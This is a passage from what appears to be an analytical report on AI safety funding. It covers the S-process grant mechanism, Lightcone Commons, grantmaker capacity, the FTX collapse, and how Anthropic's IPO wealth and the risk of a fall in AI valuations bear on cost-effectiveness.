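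The software then gives out the money in small instalments, which were $1,000 each in 2021. Each instalment goes wherever the next dollar has the highest value. Suppose one recommender has $300,000 to divide between two groups in instalments of $100,000, and gives them these values per dollar:

| Instalment to the group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Second $100,000 | 7 | 6 |
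| Third $100,000 | 3 | 4 |

1. The first instalment goes to A, because 10 is more than 8.
2. A's next instalment is now worth only 7 per dollar, so the second goes to B, at 8.
3. The third goes to A, because 7 is more than the 6 that B now offers.

A ends up with $200,000 and B with $100,000. If A's costs doubled, its first $200,000 would buy only what $100,000 bought before, at a value of 5 per dollar. B would then get the first two instalments, at values of 8 and 6 per dollar, and A would get the third. Higher costs therefore move money from A to B without the recommender having to compare the groups' salaries directly.

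Several recommenders take turns, and each considers what the others have already given. Suppose a second recommender thinks A is worthless and values B's three instalments at 9, 5 and 2. If each recommender has $200,000 and the first one starts, the first gives all of it to A and the second gives all of it to B. Acting alone, the first recommender would have given each group $100,000. A therefore gets more money with a sceptic on the panel, because the sceptic funds B and can't veto A.

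Recommenders in 2021 could also put a value on saving money. If the first recommender in the three-instalment example had set this value at 7.5, the third $100,000 would have been kept for a later round. The value works like Coefficient Giving's threshold, except that each recommender sets their own.

The funder draws similar curves to show how much money each recommender should direct. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the funder can simulate many ways of dividing the money among the recommenders and adjust the final grants. That year the software also created an artificial recommender by averaging everyone's curves.

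A grant in this system can depend heavily on a few people, and a group with one enthusiastic supporter can do better than a group that everyone thinks is fairly good. In 2024, MIRI's $54,000 came entirely from the three recommenders on the freedom track, and the six on the main track gave it nothing. MATS received $639,000, all from the main track. FAR.AI's $383,000 came from every track, with more than four fifths from the main one.

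### Weaknesses of the S-process

The curves can reward a group for asking for too much. In 2021 the default curve fell in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one. If the first dollar is worth v, the last useful dollar is number m, and the money runs out when the next dollar is worth c, the grant is:

m × (1 − c / v)

With v at 10 and c at 5, each group gets half of what it says it could use. A group that needs $200,000 gets only $100,000 if it says so, but gets the full $200,000 if it makes a case for $400,000. Recommenders could adjust the curve to correct for this, but didn't do so fully. Groups therefore have a reason to plan for growth even when a small team would do the work better.

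Recommenders also have little time for each application. According to Zvi's *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the 2026 round had over 200 applications after the first filter, and each recommender was supposed to spend 30 hours on the round. That allows less than nine minutes per application, even without meetings. Zvi spent well over 30 hours but still felt short of time, and thought the process was "clearly breaking down" because of the number of applications. After the previous round, Zvi had acknowledged relying heavily on rules of thumb because nobody could seriously investigate every promising group.

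When a round distributes more money than planned, recommenders have less time to evaluate each dollar. SFF expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million across the three tracks of its 2026 main round, but the round reached $63 million. If all 12 planned recommenders had kept to 30 hours, they would have worked one hour for every $175,000. SFF had also exceeded its estimates in all four general rounds from late 2022 to 2024, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, so the advertised budget is not a firm limit.

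### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure opened the S-process to other donors through a platform called Lightcone Commons. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, including about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million that Tallinn would give if other funders matched it.

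Funders and evaluators each rank projects in the order they would fund them, and funders can also rank the evaluators they want to follow. Funders who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if one has $3 million and another has $1 million, and both want a group to receive $100,000, they pay $75,000 and $25,000. If the smaller funder wants to raise the grant to $150,000, it pays the extra $50,000 alone.

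A funder who already trusts an evaluator can decide in two or three hours. Habryka recommends about 10 hours for choosing among unfamiliar evaluators and 50 for choosing projects directly. Most funders will therefore compare evaluators more closely than they compare research groups, and any bias in a popular evaluator's judgment will affect where a lot of money goes.

Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct and the platform charges 3%, both on top of the grants, with discounts for large funders. On $20 million, the fees before discounts would be $400,000 for evaluators and $600,000 for the platform, which handles contracts, payments and basic checks. An in-house grantmaker could also cost about 2% of the money they direct, for example if they cost $600,000 a year, including support, and direct $30 million.

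Paying evaluators a percentage of each grant they recommend favours large grants. An evaluator earns $1,000 for recommending a $50,000 grant, which would cover two and a half hours at the $400 an hour estimated earlier for a METR researcher. Recommending a $10 million grant earns $200,000, although the assessment probably won't take 200 times as long. Evaluators also earn nothing for advising a funder to keep its money. However, they have a reputation to protect, because funders can read their reasoning and stop following their advice.

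The platform drops SFF's requirements that evaluators look at every application and attend meetings, and that projects have a speculation grant. This should let evaluators concentrate on what they know, but an unusual application may attract no evaluator.

### Longview's advice to donors

Longview Philanthropy's advisers also have to satisfy donors who make the final decision. According to Manifund, Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. The private cost-effectiveness estimates it uses with larger donors may therefore influence more money than any published estimate.

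A private estimate can include things a group would not want published, such as doubts about its director. It can also use the donor's own views on how soon very capable AI will arrive. But other experts can't check it for mistakes, and a donor who knows little about the field may put too much trust in a single number.

### Where costs enter the decision

A grant's size depends mainly on what a group plans to do next, so past spending can be a poor guide to it. Redwood spent $2.92 million in 2024. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood at $36 million, about 12 times its 2024 spending. Coefficient Giving itself reports its 2026 support as more than $70 million over two years, so the $36 million may cover about one year. The 2022 grant paid about $7.1 million a year.

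The middle of Redwood's advertised salary range for researchers is $600,000, nearly four times the $155,000 in a FAR.AI advertisement for a research scientist, which may be out of date. A funder could still prefer Redwood if its researchers were more valuable by the same ratio, or if the funder couldn't find suitable people for less. There is some evidence of Redwood's quality. For instance, OpenAI brought it in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient Giving supports both Redwood and FAR.AI, so it evidently doesn't insist on one level of pay.

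Pay can also be too low for a plan to work. AIM repeatedly lost its preferred candidates over about £5,000 a year in salary. If a grantmaker sees that a budget won't attract the people a project needs, they can suggest a larger one. This raises the cost per researcher but may make the grant more cost-effective.

Funders can make part of a grant conditional when they aren't sure a group can grow. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the group needs. Resolution plans to pay well above normal nonprofit and university salaries, though it won't match the equity that frontier labs offer. It also wants computing for AI reasoning and for small and medium experiments. At METR's estimated cost of $789,000 per person per year, the guaranteed part would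 cover about 137 person-years and the whole grant about 203.

The guaranteed money lets Resolution make credible offers before it has a team, which a small group waiting for a funder can't do. Because the rest is conditional, Coefficient Giving doesn't have to pay for researchers who never join. But a group may lower its standards to meet a hiring condition, so it matters whether "successful" refers to the number of people hired or to their quality. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, although Resolution hopes to raise money from others once it has results.

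SFF can also attach a matching pledge, promising, for example, $2 for every $1 that other donors give, up to a limit. This tests whether anyone else wants to support the group and makes it less dependent on SFF. But some donors would have given anyway, in which case the match changes little, and a group with good researchers but poor fundraisers may lose out. Lightcone Commons gives such pledges no special treatment.

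An extra dollar is worth less to a group with years of reserves, because the group can do its planned work without it. Reserves can also make a funder more comfortable with a risky plan. In SFF's 2021 round, recommenders told a few groups that they needn't spend their grants soon. Groups still felt pressure to spend quickly, since a group that saves a grant may find it harder to argue that it needs another.

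### What grantmakers thought a researcher was worth

An informal survey, probably from 2024, examined how people with experience in AI alignment, especially grantmaking, compare very different uses of money. The blogger who ran it kept 50 of 61 responses, mostly rejecting people who had failed a question that tested whether they understood the task. The survey's unit of value was one extra technical alignment researcher from a programme like MATS. Respondents said how many of these researchers each alternative was worth, such as an AI journalist, a think tank or $1 million for a capable grantmaker who shared their values.

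The median answer for the $1 million implied that one researcher was worth $125,000, which the blogger rounded to $100,000. At that rate, improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth about $8.1 million. Thirteen technical AI academics, at about $620,000 each, were worth the same amount, as were 32.5 people who make good explanatory videos, at about $250,000 each. A five-point improvement meant moving the middle of the range of likely policies from the 50th to the 55th percentile of outcomes, as judged by the respondent.

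One commenter thought the policy figure was implausibly low, given that the US government can make binding rules for the leading labs. Another defended it, noting that influential AI think tanks were asking for only $2 million to $5 million, so a good grantmaker might be able to buy that much improvement. Others thought the definition was too vague for the answers to mean much.

People also disagreed about how a researcher's value compares with the cost of training one. Someone familiar with MATS's costs said that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a group of fellows, which would put that cost at $20,000 to $25,000. This suggests that MATS is good value, but the survey asked about a typical graduate, and a critic replied that an extra place would go to someone weaker. The critic added that most fellows had already spent dozens or hundreds of hours learning about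 the field, often with help that somebody else had paid for. The person defending MATS answered that its mentors choose fellows by different standards, so applicants can't be ranked in a single order, and that an extra place sometimes brings in another mentor.

The blogger tried separating respondents with policy backgrounds from those with technical backgrounds, and giving more weight to respected respondents. Neither changed the results much, but that doesn't make the values accurate. One reader thought that two researchers who fit the same flattering description could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000. The survey is better evidence of how grantmakers and researchers were thinking at the time than of what a funder should pay.

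### Too few people to make comparisons

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full time, or the equivalent, on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Including leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raised the estimate to 70 to 90. Hazell spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If the smaller group directs $1 billion a year, each person is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average.

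Limited grantmaker time favours large grants. If each investigation takes 40 hours regardless of the amount, and a grantmaker spends a third of a 2,000-hour year on other work, as Hazell did, they can investigate about 33 grants a year. To grant $30 million, they would need an average grant of about $900,000. If they investigated only $100,000 projects and approved them all, they would grant $3.3 million. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, argues that early-stage projects need many more funders and evaluators.

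Busy grantmakers also rely more on reputation, because renewing a grant to a familiar group takes less work than assessing a new one. In SFF's 2021 round, a vague doubt about an applicant's competence could seriously hurt its chances of funding when nobody had time to check it. Lower costs do little to help an unknown group if the funder can't tell whether its research is any good.

Small applicants can also wait a long time. Hazell regularly saw proposals that might have deserved funding sit in a queue or get rejected because nobody could evaluate them properly. A full SFF round takes six to eight months, though most groups receive a speculation grant within a month of its approval. Lightcone Commons planned to answer applicants within about two months of its first deadline, and Habryka hopes to hold monthly rounds later. Funders can evidently move faster on a large project they have made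 a priority. Resolution went from its first conversation with Coefficient Giving to a confirmed $160 million in six weeks.

Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by more than half in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*) and is trying to hire more grantmakers. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. When a strong candidate declines an offer, Coefficient Giving often ends up with one fewer grantmaker, and the money that person would have directed usually goes unspent for another year.

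### Do employers cause the shortage themselves?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has evaluated grants for SFF, objected that funders were partly creating this shortage. Hazell had told him that grantmakers needed to be fairly senior, with perhaps six years or more of experience. Alexander argued that, if this was true, funders should say so in their advertisements instead of appealing for help and then rejecting thousands of able applicants. For this reason, he had stopped encouraging friends to apply.

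Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient Giving had hired several people straight from university or graduate school who had directed large amounts of money within 18 months. Some posts require years of experience, and the organisation can take on only as many junior people as its managers can supervise. Hazell agreed that grantmakers needn't be senior but said that being bright and keen wasn't enough. A commenter pointed out that the graduates Muehlhauser named had all been to Harvard or Oxford, so their success may not be a good guide to how other applicants would do.

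The reply answers the claim that experience is always necessary, but it also shows that funders, like research groups, are short of supervisors. Funders that hired only experienced people would leave the next generation untrained, but supervising many juniors would take managers away from grants. Clearer job advertisements would at least save applicants time.

Alexander also questioned whether the money had to wait. Alexander thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each probably make good use of another $10 million. SFF already lets people with less experience recommend grants to groups like these after a month or two. Five such grants would total $50 million, more than the minimum Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to direct in a year. Coefficient Giving could also use SFF's quick method if it works, and SFF should stop using it if it does harm.

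Muehlhauser's main answer was that new staff would spend much of their time finding gaps and founders, which is slower than choosing among applications. Coefficient Giving also sometimes knew of problems at groups that SFF had funded. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had already supported almost all of Alexander's examples. For these reasons, a quick method can't replace all of the work, but it might still work for extra grants to groups that Coefficient Giving already knows well.

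Marcus Abramovitch doubted that the field needed many more grantmakers. Dividing an estimated 1,400 people in AI safety by 50 grantmakers gives 28 each. If an average organisation has 10 staff, each grantmaker would cover only about three organisations, even before leaving out people at companies and government institutes who don't need grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the number of people who could join the field with funding mattered more. Abramovitch was not convinced, and suggested that with so much money available, some grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves.

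Funders could also investigate each grant less. One commenter suspected that Coefficient Giving was short of grantmakers because it expected them to form such detailed opinions about each grant, and asked why it didn't lower that standard. Hazell answered in June 2026 that AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. If halving the time spent on each grant made the average grant 20% less valuable, a grantmaker who made twice as many grants of the same size would do 60% more good, provided there was enough money and enough worthwhile proposals.

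## How the supply of money changes the comparison

An expensive research group can be a poor use of money when donations are scarce, but a good one when suitable researchers are scarcer than money. The funding available for AI safety has varied widely since 2022, so funders could have ranked the same two groups differently from one year to the next.

### Two groups and two kinds of shortage

Suppose a researcher produces 10 units of value a year at group C, which spends $200,000 on each researcher. The same person would produce 14 units at group D, which spends $500,000 and provides more computing and support. C therefore produces 50 units per $1 million and D only 28.

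A donor with $10 million and an unlimited supply of researchers should fund C. The money would employ 50 people there, who would produce 500 units, or 20 people at D, who would produce 280. But if only ten suitable researchers exist, C could use $2 million and would produce 100 units, while D would use $5 million and produce 140.

D's extra $3 million then buys 40 units, or about 13 per $1 million. Funders can no longer get C's rate of 50 because C has nobody left to hire. The $3 million is therefore well spent if it would buy fewer than 40 units anywhere else.

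Between these extremes, funding both groups can be the best choice. The table assumes that every researcher could work at either group and that the donor has no other use for the money.

| Researchers available | Best use of up to $10 million | Cost | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All at D | $5.0 million | 140 |
| 20 | All at D | $10.0 million | 280 |
| 30 | 17 at C and 13 at D | $9.9 million | 352 |
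| 50 | All at C | $10.0 million | 500 |

The argument for D depends on its spending causing the higher output. If each researcher there produced only 11 units, the extra $3 million would buy 10 units instead of 40. When researchers are scarce, funders have a reason to pay for things that make them more productive, but an expensive group may still be a poor use of money.

### The boom and collapse of 2022

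The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, to AI safety and other work on the long-term future. By the middle of the year it had committed more than $100 million. People left well-paid jobs to start safety organisations, and spending more to start a project quickly looked sensible.

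FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned. Some groups never received the money the fund had promised them. Others had already spent their grants and worried that the bankruptcy would force them to repay them.

After the collapse, there was about as much money for safety work as before the boom, but more people were looking for it. In the example, this corresponds to moving down the table from 10 researchers towards 50. A group that had copied D when money was plentiful now had to compete for grants with groups that cost much less. It couldn't easily adapt, because cutting salaries or ending a lease takes time and drives staff away.

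### The tighter years

Some fieldbuilders then argued that AI safety had neglected cost-effectiveness because money had seemed plentiful, and that it could no longer do so. They favoured offices in cheaper cities and online projects in which a small team serves many people. AI Safety Camp, for example, ran its ninth edition for 133 participants with two organisers.

Zvi, an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, struggled to find worthy applicants in its 2021 round but found plenty in 2024. In 2025 there were even more good applications, and many of the groups were growing beyond what the fund could support. This is one person's impression of one fund, but because he saw all three rounds, the comparison is more useful than separate opinions from three evaluators would be.

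Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, said that a lack of staff had limited its grants in that area for a year or two. When the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

Applicants could be short of money while the biggest funder had money it wasn't spending, partly because funders disagree about what is good. A group that Open Philanthropy had turned down, or lacked the time to assess, had to economise, however much money Good Ventures had.

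### Growth in 2025 and 2026

Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, reported in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that the team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and was on course for more than $140 million in 2025. The team had tripled its headcount and roughly tripled its grants, Mendel wrote, while the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. By this account, the numbers of outstanding and ordinary grants both roughly tripled.

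If that is right, a staff shortage held down the 2024 total, and the team could spend far more without running out of good projects. The increase in spending is easy to believe, but the claim about impact is much weaker, because Mendel gave no measurements and most of the 2025 grants were too new to have produced results. The people who judged the grants had also chosen them. The post was also a recruitment advert, and its argument depended on extra grantmakers finding good projects.

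In Mendel's one detailed example, a researcher asked for $10,000 for computing, and after several conversations Mendel gave the researcher and a colleague $1 million to attempt something bigger. They founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software behaves as intended, and later raised money from investors at a high valuation. This is good evidence that a grantmaker can bring about a project nobody had proposed, but much weaker evidence that the company improves safety, since investors may value it for other reasons.

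A commenter on the post who had spoken to Coefficient Giving three times argued that most of its grantmakers lacked a good technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. If so, the team could believe that quality had held steady only because it applied the same mistaken standard in both years. An outside panel could better test whether quality held steady by rating a mixed sample of grants from 2024 and 2025 without knowing the year of each.

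The expansion could have been worthwhile even if the team was too optimistic. If average impact per dollar had really fallen by 30%, the 2025 grants would still have done about 2.5 times as much good as the 2024 grants. But the additional $100 million would have done only 58% as much good per dollar as the first $40 million, and a donor deciding whether to add more should use that lower figure.

The team also changed how it looked for projects. Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million on an open call for technical proposals that closed in April 2025, as much as the team's total for the year before. An open call can reach good researchers nobody had approached, but a second call might do less well if the best of them applied to the first.

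Mendel's claim can't apply to the much larger sums of 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, and a little over twice that in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The funder now encourages its strongest grantees to plan for larger computing budgets and higher salaries, which moves them closer to group D. It says this is urgent because organisations need time to hire and plan, so money that arrives now is worth more than money that arrives in two years. But it still expects to reject many good proposals to leave room for its most important bets. Because the money has other uses, a group that asks for D's budget still has to show that it will get more from its researchers.

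A budget can grow without raising the cost per person. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, received $68 million over three years, more than double its support from Coefficient Giving over the previous four. That is at least 2.7 times as much per year, and Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity. So its spending per unit of capacity may change little, although it may have other income.

### What employers said a hire was worth

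In surveys in 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruist organisations how much money would make up for losing a recent hire for three years. Typical answers were in the hundreds of thousands of dollars for a junior hire and in the millions for a senior one.

These answers are weak evidence of what a salary or a grant should be. Respondents did not have to pay the sums they named, and a few very high answers can dominate the average in a small survey. Employers were also valuing people they had already chosen and trained. The next applicant may be less able and will certainly need supervision.

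The salaries employers paid are also hard to reconcile with their survey answers. An organisation that would need $3 million to give up someone for three years should be willing to raise that person's pay by up to $1 million a year if nothing else would keep them. Few nonprofits behaved as if they believed this. Their answers may still have been sincere, since one large raise can force an employer to raise everyone else's pay, and some employers had no money for raises.

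The answers also depend on what else the money could buy. A researcher at group D produces 14 units a year. If the next $1 million would otherwise buy 50 units, those 14 units are worth $280,000, less than the researcher costs. If it would otherwise buy only 5 units, the same work is worth $2.8 million. An organisation can therefore value a researcher highly because it has few other good uses for money, even if the researcher isn't exceptional. For this reason, funders shouldn't apply the old figures to 2026, even after adjusting them for inflation.

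### Large offers to founders

Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, treats talent as the scarce resource. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders can get money in three stages.

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Developing an idea and building a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launching and expanding an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
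| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Exceptional founding teams, or growth at groups with a strong record |

Founders can ask for the next stage of funding as soon as the work goes well, even after three months. Coefficient Giving wants budgets to include competitive salaries and calls worries about pay "usually a solvable problem". It also pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders and has set up a talent scout programme.

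Large sums are on offer because applications are scarce. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a Coefficient Giving post from December 2025, argued that perhaps most of the activities that would help had no significant project working on them, mainly because funders received no promising proposals. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries and software to protect the development of advanced models from theft and sabotage.

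Over three years, $20 million would employ about eight people at METR's estimated cost or 21 at Forethought's. If the right people are available for less, a founder needs a good reason to spend as much per person as METR.

New organisations can also take researchers from existing ones. If D is new and hires all ten of C's researchers, D's reports will describe 140 units of work, but the field gains only 40. Donors pay $3 million more for those 40 units, provided C returns its unused $2 million. Tailwind will add much more if it attracts people from outside AI safety or from AI companies. This is one reason to ask where a founder expects to find staff. METR's difficulty hiring suggests that a large grant alone won't be enough to find them.

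### Wealth from AI companies

Sales of Anthropic shares could increase the supply of money much further. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the seven cofounders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth was worth $37.8 billion, at a company valuation of $380 billion. By the initial public offering in November, the pledge's value had tripled to $112 billion.

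Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the Anthropic and OpenAI share sales would create $370 billion of new charitable assets. If donors gave away 10% of that each year, $37 billion would go to causes of every kind. Even a 5% share for AI safety would be $1.85 billion, about as much as all the funders in Manifund's table expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

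Much of this money may arrive late or never. Both share sales were supposed to happen in 2026, but OpenAI has postponed its sale until 2027, according to Newcomer's *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever*. The cofounders' promises are voluntary and they can withdraw them, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. A historian of philanthropy told KSL that few technology executives had managed to give away their fortunes, though the sense of danger around AI might make these donors give faster.

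Anthropic is setting aside 5% of its shares, worth $48 billion at an earlier valuation, for a Public Benefit Fund, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*. The intended recipients include nonprofits and groups hit hard by technological change, so safety research may get only a small part of the money.

If a group that expects this money waits to grow, it may have nobody ready to use a large grant in 2027. If it signs leases and raises salaries now, it could end up like the groups that relied on FTX. Pilot projects and fixed-term contracts cost more per month but are easier to end.

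### If AI valuations fall

Money from AI shares can shrink quickly. Anthropic's value reached $1.5 trillion when trading began, but five days later the shares were below their IPO price and the company was worth just over $1 trillion, according to Dagens PS. Donors who could not yet sell had no way to avoid the fall.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent reported that Claude had put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Both are guesses, but a risk of that size is too large for an organisation with long commitments to ignore.

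An 80% fall would cut the cofounders' $112 billion to about $22 billion, still slightly more than the roughly $21 billion that Forbes India's *Change agents* attributed to Moskovitz's personal fortune and Good Ventures in late 2025. So a crash needn't leave the field poorer than it was before the boom, as long as the donors still gave. Groups that had already expanded to match the higher figure would be most at risk.

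Existing funders might not be able to fill the gap if, as Chen suspects, Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends heavily on AI. Moskovitz's direct exposure to Anthropic looked small in November 2025, when the stake he and his wife held through a nonprofit vehicle was worth about $500 million. Even at five times that value, it would be modest beside $21 billion. The larger risk is indirect, since a crash that cut the AI companies' value by 80% would probably also hurt other technology shares.

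Stan concluded more broadly that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Having more donors reduces that dependence only if their money comes from different sources. Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz, as Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy. If many of the next donors hold AI shares, the number of funders could rise along with the risk of losing them together.

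Suppose group D employs ten researchers for $5 million a year and gets half its income from people who hold AI shares. If their giving falls by 80%, D loses $2 million a year, the cost of four researchers. Money also becomes scarce everywhere, so C becomes the better buy just as D needs new donors. Grants paid in advance would protect D for a while. Donors can also help by selling some shares early and keeping the proceeds in cash.

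A crash might matter less than these figures suggest. One commenter on Chen's questions thought funding might be worth less in that case, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. Frontier labs would probably also cut pay and jobs, which would make it cheaper for nonprofits to hire. But valuations could fall without the danger falling too, as in Chen's example of a government that shuts down Anthropic in favour of a competitor's system.

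### Where money is still short

Some groups lack money even in the current funding boom. The clearest case is political advocacy in the United States, where the law stops private foundations such as Good Ventures from paying for election campaigns and tightly restricts their support for lobbying. Astral Codex Ten wrote in September 2026 that billionaires had covered most of the obvious opportunities, but that candidates and some partisan organisations couldn't take certain kinds of institutional money and needed small donors. Anthropic's new fund won't help them, because the company has ruled out political donations and lobbying.

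An individual who can give to such groups may therefore do more good there than by adding to a large research grant, provided the campaign is useful. MIRI is also short of money. Good Ventures no longer supports it, and it fell far short of its fundraising target while Coefficient Giving was doubling its own grants.

Small projects are underfunded because busy grantmakers have little time to assess them. At $400 an hour, a 40-hour investigation would cost $16,000, more than many of the applicants request. In July 2026 a new platform, grantmaking.ai, offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and let the community share its assessments, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. The $1 million could fund 20 to 200 projects, but it is about a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

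The UK's Alignment Project funds some intermediate-sized projects. Its £27 million was to back about 60 projects, an average of at most £450,000 each, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That would pay for several researchers at the Alan Turing Institute for a year, but not for one researcher at METR's estimated cost.

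The shortage is far more severe in China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, reported that independent AI safety work there had "basically no money", compared with an estimated $250 million to $600 million a year from Western philanthropists. Graduates who want to work on AI risk can seek a place on an underfunded doctoral programme or one of a few government-backed jobs. Most who find neither treat it as a hobby. The state funds safety research, notably at Shanghai AI Lab, but its institutions also have other priorities and leave less room for unpopular ideas.

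A Western funder's next $1 million might do a great deal of good in China, but the funder has no straightforward legal way to spend it there. By the reasoning of the example, China should be an excellent place to look for a group like C, because it has able people with few other ways to do this work. However, a 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. In the years after the law passed, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80% to 90% of their funding from abroad to getting about the same share from within China. Chinese donors, mostly companies, tend to support established causes such as health and education.
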